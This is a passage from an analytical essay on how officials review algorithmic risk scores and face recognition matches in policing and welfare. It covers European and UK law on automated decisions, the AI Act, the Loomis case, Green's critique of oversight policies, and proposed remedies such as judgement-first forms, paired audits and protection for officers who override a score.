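The two explanations make different predictions. If detectives are simply careless, they should fail to check a suspect's whereabouts about as often after running the face search themselves as after getting the result from another department. If the handover matters, they should check less often when another department sends the result, but more often if that department states which picture it searched and how many other candidates came up. West Fargo allegedly declined to seek a warrant on the lead that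 Fargo pursued. That would fit the second prediction, but it is one case, and West Fargo may have had other reasons.

A police force could test this by giving detectives the same practice case but describing the lead to some as an anonymous tip, to others as the result of their own software search, and to the rest as an identification by a colleague in another department. Suppose 60% look for an alibi after the tip or their own search, but only 30% do after the colleague's identification. The handover would then be the problem, and software would matter only as another source of leads to hand over. Suppose instead that the detectives are told the colleague also used software, and 60% look for an alibi after the tip but only 30% after either of the other leads. They would then be trusting the software regardless of which office had used it.

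Records of real cases could also help if they include the leads police dropped, such as a match a detective abandons after learning that the search used only the picture on a fake card.

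## Legal rules on human review

Laws on automated decisions often apply only if no person makes the decision. When a score passes through several offices, a court may therefore have to determine which step was the decision. An agency can often stay outside these laws by calling its score "advice" and having an official sign the result. A duty officer's signature may have this effect even if she leaves the risk level unchanged.

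Police forces have had little reason to worry about laws on solely automated decisions. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says in *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, its guide to the rules before 2026, that such decisions with an adverse outcome are rare in law enforcement. *When is a decision automated* (Palmiotto, 2024) examines public decisions on migration and asylum and argues that legal definitions miss systems that assist officials without replacing them.

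### Two European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The privacy think tank FPF (2022) notes that the rule already existed under the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 and derives from a similar provision in an earlier law.

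Police work mostly falls under a separate law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive. The *Opinion on some key issues of the Law Enforcement Directive (EU 2016/680)* (2017) explains that the Directive covers authorities that use personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crimes or to carry out criminal penalties. Which law applies therefore depends on the purpose as well as the organisation. The Directive applies when a police force assesses a woman's risk of attack, because the force is trying to prevent a crime. If the same force scored job applicants, the GDPR would normally apply. A benefits agency usually works under the GDPR.

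Article 11 of the Directive (reproduced on the UK's legislation website as *Automated individual decision-making*, 2020) requires EU states to prohibit solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person or have an adverse legal effect on them. National or EU law may authorise exceptions, but it must give the person at least the right to have a human intervene. Unlike the GDPR, Article 11 has no exception for consent, and a person's consent would mean little while they were under police investigation.

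Neither article says how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. On a literal reading, one click might be enough. Green reports that European data protection authorities reject this reading and that their guidance on the GDPR requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK regulator also did not accept that rubber-stamping a decision takes it outside the rule.

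### The credit score that counted as a decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, found another way to deal with people who decide in name only. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, it treated the advice itself as the decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her its data on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

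A German court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision. The CJEU set out three conditions. First, there had to be a decision, which it read broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Second, the decision had to rest solely on automated processing, which nobody disputed for SCHUFA's scoring. Third, it had to affect the person significantly. On this third condition, the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Because the score played "a determining role" in the refusal, the CJEU held that producing it was itself a decision under Article 22.

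The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, SCHUFA could withhold that information because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not provide it because it generally did not have it. The duty officer is in a similar position, because she would have to answer for the level but only the ministry or its designers could explain how the system calculated it.

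The ruling made credit scores of this kind unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied, and left the German court to examine whether German law authorised them. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the finding depends on the German court's account of how strongly lenders relied on the score. A similar score might not count as a decision if lenders treated it as one consideration among several.

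### A police score followed in 95% of cases

Spanish police reportedly keep VioGén's risk level in about 95% of cases, which seems close to the "almost all" cases described in SCHUFA. But that ruling was on the GDPR, while VioGén's police assessments fall under the Law Enforcement Directive. Both laws use the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so a court could apply the same reasoning to a police score. It is unconfirmed whether any court had done so by late 2026.

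The comparison has two weaknesses. First, SCHUFA calculated its score without the bank's help, whereas the Spanish officer talks to the woman, checks what she says and enters the answers, so the ministry could argue that human judgement is already part of the score. Second, the legal question is whether the recipient draws strongly on the score. An adherence rate does not measure that, because officers might have chosen the same level without it.

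A claimant has a better argument when the officer wants a lower level. The rules do not let her choose one, so the system's result and the compulsory measures stand. She supplied the answers, but no one can then lower the level or reduce the measures. If closer monitoring significantly affects the man, he could argue that the decision about him was automated, without needing an adherence rate to show it.

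A successful claim might not end the use of the score. Spain would have to show that a law authorised its use and provided safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention. Responsibility would also shift from the officer to whoever runs the system. That might help a woman whose risk level was set too low, because the ministry knows the weights and can correct a fault that affects thousands of cases.

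A legal test based on how often staff follow an algorithm can also give agencies an incentive to reject correct advice. Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, and its agency wants an override rate of 10% to be safe in court. Even if staff find all 20 errors, they must reject correct advice in another 80 cases to reach 100 overrides. The agency would do better to show the court how its staff examine cases.

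### Airline passengers and opaque criteria

The CJEU had already considered opacity in 2022, in case C-817/19, which concerned an EU law under which states automatically check airline passengers' data for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. The court is usually read as ruling out self-learning AI that could change the criteria for these checks without human review. If nobody could tell why a program had picked out a passenger, the passenger might be unable to challenge the result effectively.

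The court also required a person to review every match individually before it went to the authorities that might act on it, and said those authorities should prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the automated result. A reviewer who clears a passenger therefore does not have to prove the program wrong. Under Allegheny's high-risk default, by contrast, the proposal stands unless a supervisor justifies rejecting it.

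The ruling concerns passenger data, so it does not directly govern other police tools. Even if it did, its ban on self-learning criteria would not cover VioGén, because VioGén's weights are fixed. But the court's concern that people should be able to challenge decisions effectively could extend to a simple formula that an agency keeps secret, since it is no easier to contest than a complex model.

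### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the rules on automated decisions because its duties for "high-risk" systems also cover systems that only make recommendations. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, shows that Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse its result, and stop it.

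Knowing that a system can be wrong may not help much, since Skitka's students knew that their monitoring aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Article 14 also concentrates on the individual overseer and the design of the system, so a force could meet those requirements and still have a sergeant who questions officers whenever they override the advice but never when they follow it. Article 26(2) comes closer to the problem because it requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with competence, training and authority. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, argues that people lack authority if their manager reviews each override as an exception. That reading would rule out much ordinary police supervision. A more workable version would let sergeants review overrides if they also reviewed a similar share of the cases in which officers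 followed the advice.

Whether VioGén falls under the Act is debatable. To count as an AI system, it must infer from its input how to generate an output, and the Spanish ministry says VioGén uses no machine learning and has fixed cut-offs. If the Act does apply, a rule that lets officers raise a risk level but not lower it is hard to reconcile with the power to "disregard, override or reverse" a result, though the ministry could argue that the restriction is proportionate when lives are at stake.

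The Act is stricter about systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who relies on the first catches no further errors.

Yet police may not have to meet this requirement, because EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A wrong match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception may remove the second reviewer where an error does the most harm. An officer following a suspect through a station may not have time to find two colleagues, but that would better justify an exception for urgent cases than one for a whole field of work. For live face recognition in public places, Osborne Clarke's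 text also bans decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, and the exception does not affect this ban.

### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Article 5 of the Act prohibits using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. The ban would clearly cover a system that gave every resident of a district a crime score based on age, address and employment. Forecasts for map squares, such as those in Berlin and Amsterdam, fall outside the ban as long as they do not score individuals.

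The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. A detective who has placed a suspect's phone at a burglary could therefore use software to help assess the evidence. The facts have to come first, so calling the software "support" is not enough to exempt it. This condition could prevent some of the double counting that occurs when a case passes between offices.

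A ban on predictions based solely on profiling will be hard to enforce. A detective may become interested in a man because of a score, find a weak link to a crime, and then write the report as though the link had come first. A developer could also add one old arrest to a profile and claim that the prediction no longer rests solely on profiling. A court would then have to find out how much the arrest changed the score, which requires access to the calculation.

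### Dates after the Omnibus

The rules on high-risk systems did not yet apply to police in late 2026 because an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), had postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the starting date for uses such as law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). The delay covers Article 14, including the two-person check. The ban on predicting crime from a profile already applied, and the Omnibus left it in place.

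The European Parliament and Council explain that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were not ready in time. The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among people using their systems. They now have to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level. A police force can cite a short online course as such a measure, although officers who take it may be no better able to question a score.

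### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a decision that a person merely rubber-stamps still counts as solely automated. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The provisions, including new rules for police, came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

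It is uncertain whether the duty officer's involvement would count as meaningful. She interviewed the woman, entered the answers and had the power to change the level, which suggests that it would. But she left the result alone although she thought it was wrong, so her judgement did not affect the outcome. The Act does not specify whether a reviewer must use her judgement or only be able to use it. Ministers can settle such questions by regulation, with Parliament's approval, but it is unconfirmed whether they had done so by October 2026.

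The same law uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. The duty officer had that opportunity, so her case would not count as entirely automated under this test. The contrast suggests that Parliament wanted more from police than an opportunity to reject the result.

| Rule | When a decision counts as automated | Consequence |
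|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | It rests solely on automated processing, which can include a score that the recipient draws strongly on | Prohibited unless a contract, a law or consent permits it |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | It rests solely on automated processing | Prohibited unless a law with safeguards authorises it |
| UK police rules since February 2026 | No person is meaningfully involved | Generally allowed with safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
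| UK rules for intelligence services | No person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it | Separate restrictions apply |

The UK broadened its definition of solely automated decisions but relaxed the restrictions on them. The previous police rule, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* (2018), prohibited significant decisions by solely automated means unless the law required or authorised them. Police may now generally make such decisions if they inform the person affected and let that person comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as biometric data used for identification, still need explicit consent or legal authority.

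Police can also skip these safeguards if applying them would, for example, obstruct an investigation or endanger public security. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This has an advantage over a right to request review, because the force must reconsider it even if the person never learns of the decision. But the reviewer may start after colleagues have searched a home or made an arrest, when admitting a mistake is more awkward.

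### State v. Loomis

The best-known US ruling on human review of algorithmic advice is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. It concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested within two years. Green explains that the court let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The scores could inform parts of a sentence but not determine it, and they had to come with a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. It is unconfirmed whether Wisconsin's courts still used COMPAS in 2026.

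Green considers this circular, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and so has no use if it may inform only sentences the judge would have passed anyway. His criticism is a little too strong, because a court can consistently say that a score may tip a close case and then find that it did not tip this one. But only the judge can say what the sentence would otherwise have been, and people often do not notice that advice has influenced them, so the statement that makes the sentence lawful is almost impossible to check.

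### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and papers on American risk tools that describe how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches fail because people cannot oversee algorithms in the way these policies require.

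He cites research published in 2020 in which London police officers checked matches from live face recognition and judged them correct at three times the actual rate. In other studies he cites, explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system. He thinks the task itself is part of the problem. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions.

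The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than that people cannot oversee algorithms. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's hotline staff were less likely to follow scores distorted by a software fault. Dutch civil servants rejected a score said to be accurate in more than nine out of ten cases. Green also cites judges who override algorithms too often and police who override them too rarely, a difference that is hard to explain by a general human weakness. Rank, workload and the likely consequences of each mistake differ between a courtroom and a police station, and a law that requires only a human reviewer does not change any of them.

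Second, Green claims that human review makes flawed tools look acceptable. His example is a system that Austria's public employment service used to help decide what support job seekers received. The agency praised the system as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out its limitations, the agency described the result as only a "second opinion" that staff had to review. The agency could therefore take credit for the algorithm's accuracy and hold caseworkers responsible for its errors. Green wrote in 2022, and it is unconfirmed whether the agency used the system in 2026.

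Calling the score a "second opinion" would be fair if Austrian caseworkers assessed job seekers before seeing it, as the teams in Colorado did when assessing reports. If caseworkers saw the score first, their own view was the second opinion, and they might have had to explain why it differed.

A human reviewer can do little to correct a very inaccurate tool. Green reports that Detroit's police chief put the error rate of the city's face recognition system at 96%. At that rate, a reviewer of 100 matches who caught 70% of the 96 wrong ones and accepted all four correct ones would still approve about 29 wrong matches, or 88% of all those she approved. She would have to catch about 24 of every 25 errors for most of the matches she approved to be correct. When a wrong match led to a wrongful arrest, the chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, who were in the position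 that Elish calls a moral crumple zone. It is unconfirmed whether Detroit still used this system in 2026.

### A test before adoption

Green would therefore examine the tool and the agency before any official has to review a result. He would rule out some uses from the start because greater accuracy would not make them just, and he mentions critics who put face recognition and predictive policing in this group. For other tools, the agency would ask how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. Trust in an algorithm depends on rigorous tests of its accuracy and fairness, and on openness about its code and data.

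| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm less trustworthy** | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Algorithm more trustworthy** | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would have to test how the two perform together. Green suggests laboratory experiments with lay people first and then with the staff who would use the tool. An elected body or the public would review the results and could refuse permission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a similar procedure since 2018, requiring city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. After adopting the tool, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use it, for instance by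 checking overrides for racial disparities.

Requiring a city to defend a system's error rate before buying it would deal with Detroit's problem much better than adding another reviewer. Laboratory tests of human review are less convincing unless they include the actual form, a realistic caseload and a superior who asks about overrides. Public approval can also become a formality if councillors rely only on the agency's own report, as a prosecutor may rely on a detective's summary.

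The procedure would delay good tools as well as bad ones. In Northampton County, risk scores led to more help for the children at highest risk and fewer later reports of maltreatment. A year's wait for approval would have delayed these benefits, and a council should weigh such delays against the harm the procedure might prevent.

### In defence of human review

Green does not want to abolish human review, and there are good reasons to keep it. People can know things that no dataset contains, such as the man's appearance at the new flat. A mediocre reviewer is also better than none if the tool is reasonably accurate. Practitioners interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* say that oversight was never meant to manage every risk.

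Review also gives the person affected somebody who can listen to an objection and has the power to act on it, a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure. Even if a tool is right in 97% of cases, a claimant in the other 3% needs an official who will look at her documents. Green objects that a right to request human intervention puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to use it. This is a reason to make review automatic in serious cases and to pay for legal help, rather than to remove the reviewer.

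Angela Lipps needed an official who could look at her bank records and drop the charges. No test of the face recognition software before its purchase would have shown that she was in Tennessee on the day of the fraud. By the time officials saw the records, she had spent more than five months in jail, so a right to human review also needs a deadline.

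## What makes overriding easier

A deadline for human review does little good if the reviewer is reluctant to overrule the advice. An agency can reduce that reluctance by changing the order of the work, what the system displays, who has to give reasons, or what happens to staff who turn out to be wrong. Almost none of these changes has been tested in a working police force, so the case for them rests mostly on laboratory experiments and models.

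### Judgement before advice

The duty officer saw the system's "low risk" rating before anyone asked for her opinion. If the form had required her to choose a level first, she might have picked "high". She could still have deferred to the system, but the file would have shown that she initially disagreed with it.

Researchers use the same procedure to measure how far people rely on advice. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to prove they had read it. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again. Comparing the two predictions shows who changed their mind after seeing the advice.

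People who have already committed to a view seem more likely to keep it if they were confident at the start. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 trials in which 27 participants first gave an answer that differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (95% confidence interval 25% to 55%). If participants at one level of confidence switched half the time, those two points higher would switch about a quarter of the time.

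Confident people's resistance to AI advice is useful only if they are more often right. The analysis adjusted for whether the participant and the AI were correct, so confidence was associated with resistance even among people who were equally right or wrong. The researchers chose this exploratory analysis after the experiment. Because everyone in these trials answered before seeing the advice, the result does not show whether they would have deferred more if they had seen it first.

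The closest evidence from officials is the Colorado study, in which a high score changed a team's first assessment only twice. Every team made that assessment before seeing the score, so the study has no comparison group, and something other than the order of the work may explain the teams' independence.

The main drawback of easier overriding is that staff may reject good advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research showing that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement, which is when good advice would help most. But it also cites a study in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed at first.

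Staff can also defeat the procedure. An officer who expects the advice to be "low" and wants no trouble can enter "low" as her own view, even if she thinks the risk is high. If she recorded "high" and then accepted "low", the file would look terrible after an attack. That prospect may make her override advice she doubts, but it may also lead her to hide her doubt.

### Withholding uncertain scores

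If the system shows no score, an official can't be penalized for departing from it. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding some scores can therefore improve decisions, even though the official has less information.

In one example, an official and a system each have separate evidence about a case, and the two pieces count equally. The system's estimate of the risk can be anywhere from 25% to 75%, and the official treats an estimate above 50% as advice to act. A needless action is as bad as a missed harm, so she should act when the risk, on all the evidence, is above 50%. But suppose a missed harm after advice to act is 1.5 times as bad for her as it would otherwise be. When the system advises action, she will then act whenever the risk is above 40%, and so act needlessly too often.

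Now suppose the system shows nothing when its estimate is close to 50%. She reads the blank as "about 50%", fears no penalty and relies on her own evidence. Working through the example for 10,000 cases gives these results:

| Estimates withheld | Share of cases | Extra errors without a penalty | Extra errors with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 73 |
| 45% to 55% | 20% | 3 | 57 |
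| 35% to 65% | 60% | 90 | 103 |
| All | 100% | 417 | 417 |

The extra errors come on top of about 3,300 that even perfect use of the evidence would not prevent. Withholding the middle fifth of the estimates prevents 16 errors because they gave her little information and the ones above 50% distorted her decisions. Withholding three-fifths of the estimates does more harm than the penalty did. Without a penalty, withholding any estimates makes decisions worse.

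Adding "don't know" to the possible answers "act" and "no action" helps more when a system gives only a recommendation, without a score, because it tells the official that the case is close. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if the system gives this answer in suitably chosen cases, and the answer carries no penalty, the official's decisions will on average be at least as good as those that either she or the system would make alone. Based on their model, they suggest leaving out any explicit recommendation when a system displays a full score, as Allegheny County does for most reports.

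This is a mathematical result, and nobody appears to have tested it on officials whose superiors review their overrides. The gain also depends on the designers knowing which cases are uncertain and on the system acting on that knowledge. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and still not hand the case to a person unless somebody has built in a way to do so. VioGén has a further difficulty because its risk level triggers compulsory measures. If the system left the level blank, no measures would be triggered until the officer chose one, and at two in the morning the woman might have to wait.

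### Reasons and audits in both directions

If staff had to explain following the advice as well as overriding it, neither choice would be easier to justify. The official in the earlier example overrode the advice in 80 of 1,000 cases and gave way in another 120 to avoid having to justify herself. If following the advice took as much effort to justify as overriding it, she would give way only when she found the advice convincing.

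The question has to be the same whether an official accepts or overrides the system's advice. An official can write "I agree with the system" in three seconds, but "Which facts support this level?" is equally hard to answer whichever level she chose.

At five minutes each, writing reasons for the 80 overrides takes under seven hours, but writing them for all 1,000 cases takes 83, which a short-staffed unit doesn't have. The agency could instead ask for reasons only in a random 10% of cases, picked by computer after the decision. This would take about eight hours, and officers who override would be no more likely to have to write reasons than officers who follow the advice. If the form already records a first judgement, the agency could ask for reasons whenever that judgement differs from the advice, whichever the officer finally follows. That would take about 17 hours, though it gives staff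 another motive to enter the advice they expect as their first judgement.

Even if officials must give reasons whether they follow advice or override it, audits can still subject overrides to more scrutiny. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for instance 10%, with different kinds of outcome in the sample. But it also recommends recording and analysing all overrides. At that rate, an official's decision would have a one in ten chance of being reviewed if she followed the advice, but would certainly be reviewed if she overrode it. The difference matters less if the analysts look for patterns and never learn who made the decision.

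If the auditors sample 10% of each group from the 1,000 cases, they get 92 decisions that followed the advice and only eight overrides, too few to judge whether overrides are any good. Taking 40 of each allows a better comparison, but the auditors then examine half of all overrides and about 4% of the other decisions. They could sample the same percentage of each group over a longer period, or take equal numbers and remove the names. They should also read each file without knowing how the case ended, to avoid hindsight bias.

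There appears to be no trial of equal reasons or paired audits in a police force. The arithmetic shows only that the burden of these measures can be modest.

### Protection for staff who disagree

A rule against disciplining staff for honest overrides that turn out badly would directly address their fear of blame. No police force seems to have published such a rule for algorithmic advice.

The EDPS checklist comes closest to protecting operators who override. It says that the task description should explicitly mention the power to override, and that failures should prompt a search for root causes rather than scapegoating. It also gives operators "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system if they suspect a general fault, "without risk of reprisal or adverse consequences". That protection does not clearly cover a duty officer who changes one level in one case, which is a much more common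 kind of disagreement.

The checklist also recommends a formal procedure for disagreements between a person and a highly confident system, with a tie-breaker and, if necessary, a decision by senior management. This is sensible for a decision to withdraw someone's income, but it could work against the officer if she again had to ask a superior's permission each time she wanted to change a risk level.

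A force that wanted to protect individual overrides would have to define good faith by what the officer did. It might ask whether she made the usual inquiries and recorded a fact about the case, such as that the man had turned up at the new flat. The same test should apply when she follows the advice, since protecting only overrides would make them the safe choice whatever the facts. A prejudiced officer can still pass this test by writing down a plausible fact. A supervisor would have to review many of his cases together to notice the prejudice, and the force would need to keep the power to act on such a pattern. An internal rule also can't protect anyone from press criticism or a lawsuit.

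A fault report can lead to a change that helps everybody, while raising the level in a single case helps only one woman. If the duty officer reports that no question covers a man who turns up at an address he should not know, the designers can consider adding one. Adensamer and colleagues recommend formal channels for complaints and feedback, both inside and outside the organisation, so that errors come to light early. Allegheny's hotline has a channel of this kind for scores that seem wrong. Somebody has to spend time reading the reports, and staff will soon stop sending them if nothing changes.

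### Mapping responsibility with Vera

Reports also need to reach someone who can change the system. When the Dutch data protection authority consulted on its guidelines for meaningful human intervention, several respondents asked how to avoid making the reviewer responsible for the whole process, according to the authority's summary, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). Vera, the Austrian prototype for mapping responsibility, is meant to address this before a system goes into use.

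The program's questions about tasks, consequences and authority cover every stage from the decision to buy the system to its evaluation. Other questions cover which groups can communicate with or complain to each other. The program flags unassigned tasks, responsibility without authority, evaluators who are not independent because they have other tasks, people responsible for an area in which they have no task, and groups that lack a necessary channel for communication or complaints.

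For the invented police station, Vera would probably flag the duty officer, who bears the consequences of incorrect use but cannot change the questionnaire and may have no way to reach the people who can. The force could then give her a way to contact them, or move part of the responsibility to whoever designed the questionnaire.

The pandemic prevented case studies, so Adensamer and colleagues instead discussed the tool with academics and with representatives of Austrian employers and workers. These people could judge whether the questions made sense, but not whether a manager would answer them honestly or act on the results. The tool assumes an organisation with a hierarchy and a division of labour, which fits a police force well. It is unconfirmed whether anyone still used it in 2026.

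*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) proposes design rules for keeping responsibility assigned when an agency adopts AI. It argues that such rules are feasible, so an institution that leaves responsibility unassigned would be clearly negligent. That might give managers a stronger reason to fill in Vera's questionnaire than the prospect of a clear chart.

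### More rules in the Netherlands Police

Most of these remedies add a form, a procedure or a post. In *Organizing for Responsible Algorithmization* (2026), Donatz-Fest examined how the Netherlands Police tried to use algorithms responsibly. She found that this kind of "bureaucratic response" can both help and hinder, and she recommends combining it with quick practical fixes and lasting changes to the organisation. The study interprets qualitative material from one force, so it cannot show how often a new rule backfires.

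The Netherlands Police Academy's *Responsible data use in criminal investigations?* quotes the head of a data-driven policing programme who wanted rules, training and checks for data like those for the use of force. But checks that are bearable for the use of force may be unworkable for data, because officers consult data all day long, whereas they use force in incidents that people notice.

A good rule can change in use, as happened with MONOcam, one of the force's own cameras. It photographs drivers who seem to be holding a phone, and two officers must check each picture independently before a fine goes out. Utrecht University's *How the Dutch police aim to use algorithms responsibly* reports that Donatz-Fest was impressed by these safeguards. In practice, more than two officers looked at some photographs, and a detective asked a traffic officer for one because it might show a suspect in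 a firearms incident. The camera had been in use since July 2021, and its status in 2026 is unconfirmed.

These departures mainly threatened drivers' privacy, and there is no sign that they weakened the two checks. But a requirement for equal reasons could also fail in practice if officers paste the same sentence into every file. The force addressed some of the risks that Donatz-Fest identified by watching people work, which suggests that an agency should observe its staff at work before it writes a second rule to fix the first.

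### Whether more overrides mean better decisions

The main objection to all these remedies is that the advice may be better than the judgement that replaces it. ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit guidance, warns that reviewers can introduce new errors. They can also introduce bias, as did the American judges whose departures from risk scores were harsher for Black defendants. EDPS adds that a system which needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not be in use. If a tool is bad enough, not using it is better than making it easier to override.

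An override log cannot settle the question. Suppose again that an official disagrees with the advice in 200 cases, each with only two possible decisions. Her first judgement is right in 80 of them and the advice is right in the other 120. The agency then makes overriding easier.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first judgements she kept (of 80) | 48 | 72 |
| Wrong first judgements she gave up (of 120) | 88 | 52 |
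| Correct decisions (of 200) | 136 | 124 |
| Overrides that were correct | 48 of 80 (60%) | 72 of 140 (51%) |

After the change, she makes 12 more errors than before, because only 24 of the 60 additional overrides are right. The log still looks reassuring because most of her overrides overall are correct, so the agency has to judge a reform by the overrides it adds.

The agency also has to decide how bad each kind of error is. If overrides can only raise a risk level, as in VioGén, the 24 correct ones prevent missed harms and the 36 incorrect ones cause needless action. If a missed harm is four times as bad as a needless action, the gain is 96 (24 × 4) and the loss is 36, so the reform is worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy.

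To fill in such a table, an agency needs the official's first judgement, the advice, the final decision and a way to tell which was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the first three and the correct answer to separate people who rightly keep their own view from those who wrongly abandon it, and people who rightly accept advice from those who wrongly resist it. The agency should also record the affected person's group, where the law allows it, and compare how often staff override the same advice for different groups.

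It is hard to find out whether the system or the person overriding it was right, because protection may prevent the attack that would have proved a high risk level correct. The EDPS checklist offers a partial solution. It suggests testing staff periodically without the system, and inserting simulated errors where this puts nobody at risk. The agency knows the right answer in these cases, though staff may take more care if they suspect a test.

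A trial would give better evidence. The Spanish ministry could introduce a judgement-first form in randomly chosen police stations, then compare later violence against all the women there with later violence against women at other stations, whether or not anyone changed their risk level. The trial would need about 4,400 low-risk women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 14% to 12% in the share who report further harm, and more if it assigned whole stations rather than single cases. Spain has over 100,000 active cases and could manage this, but a small force would have to pool its data with others.
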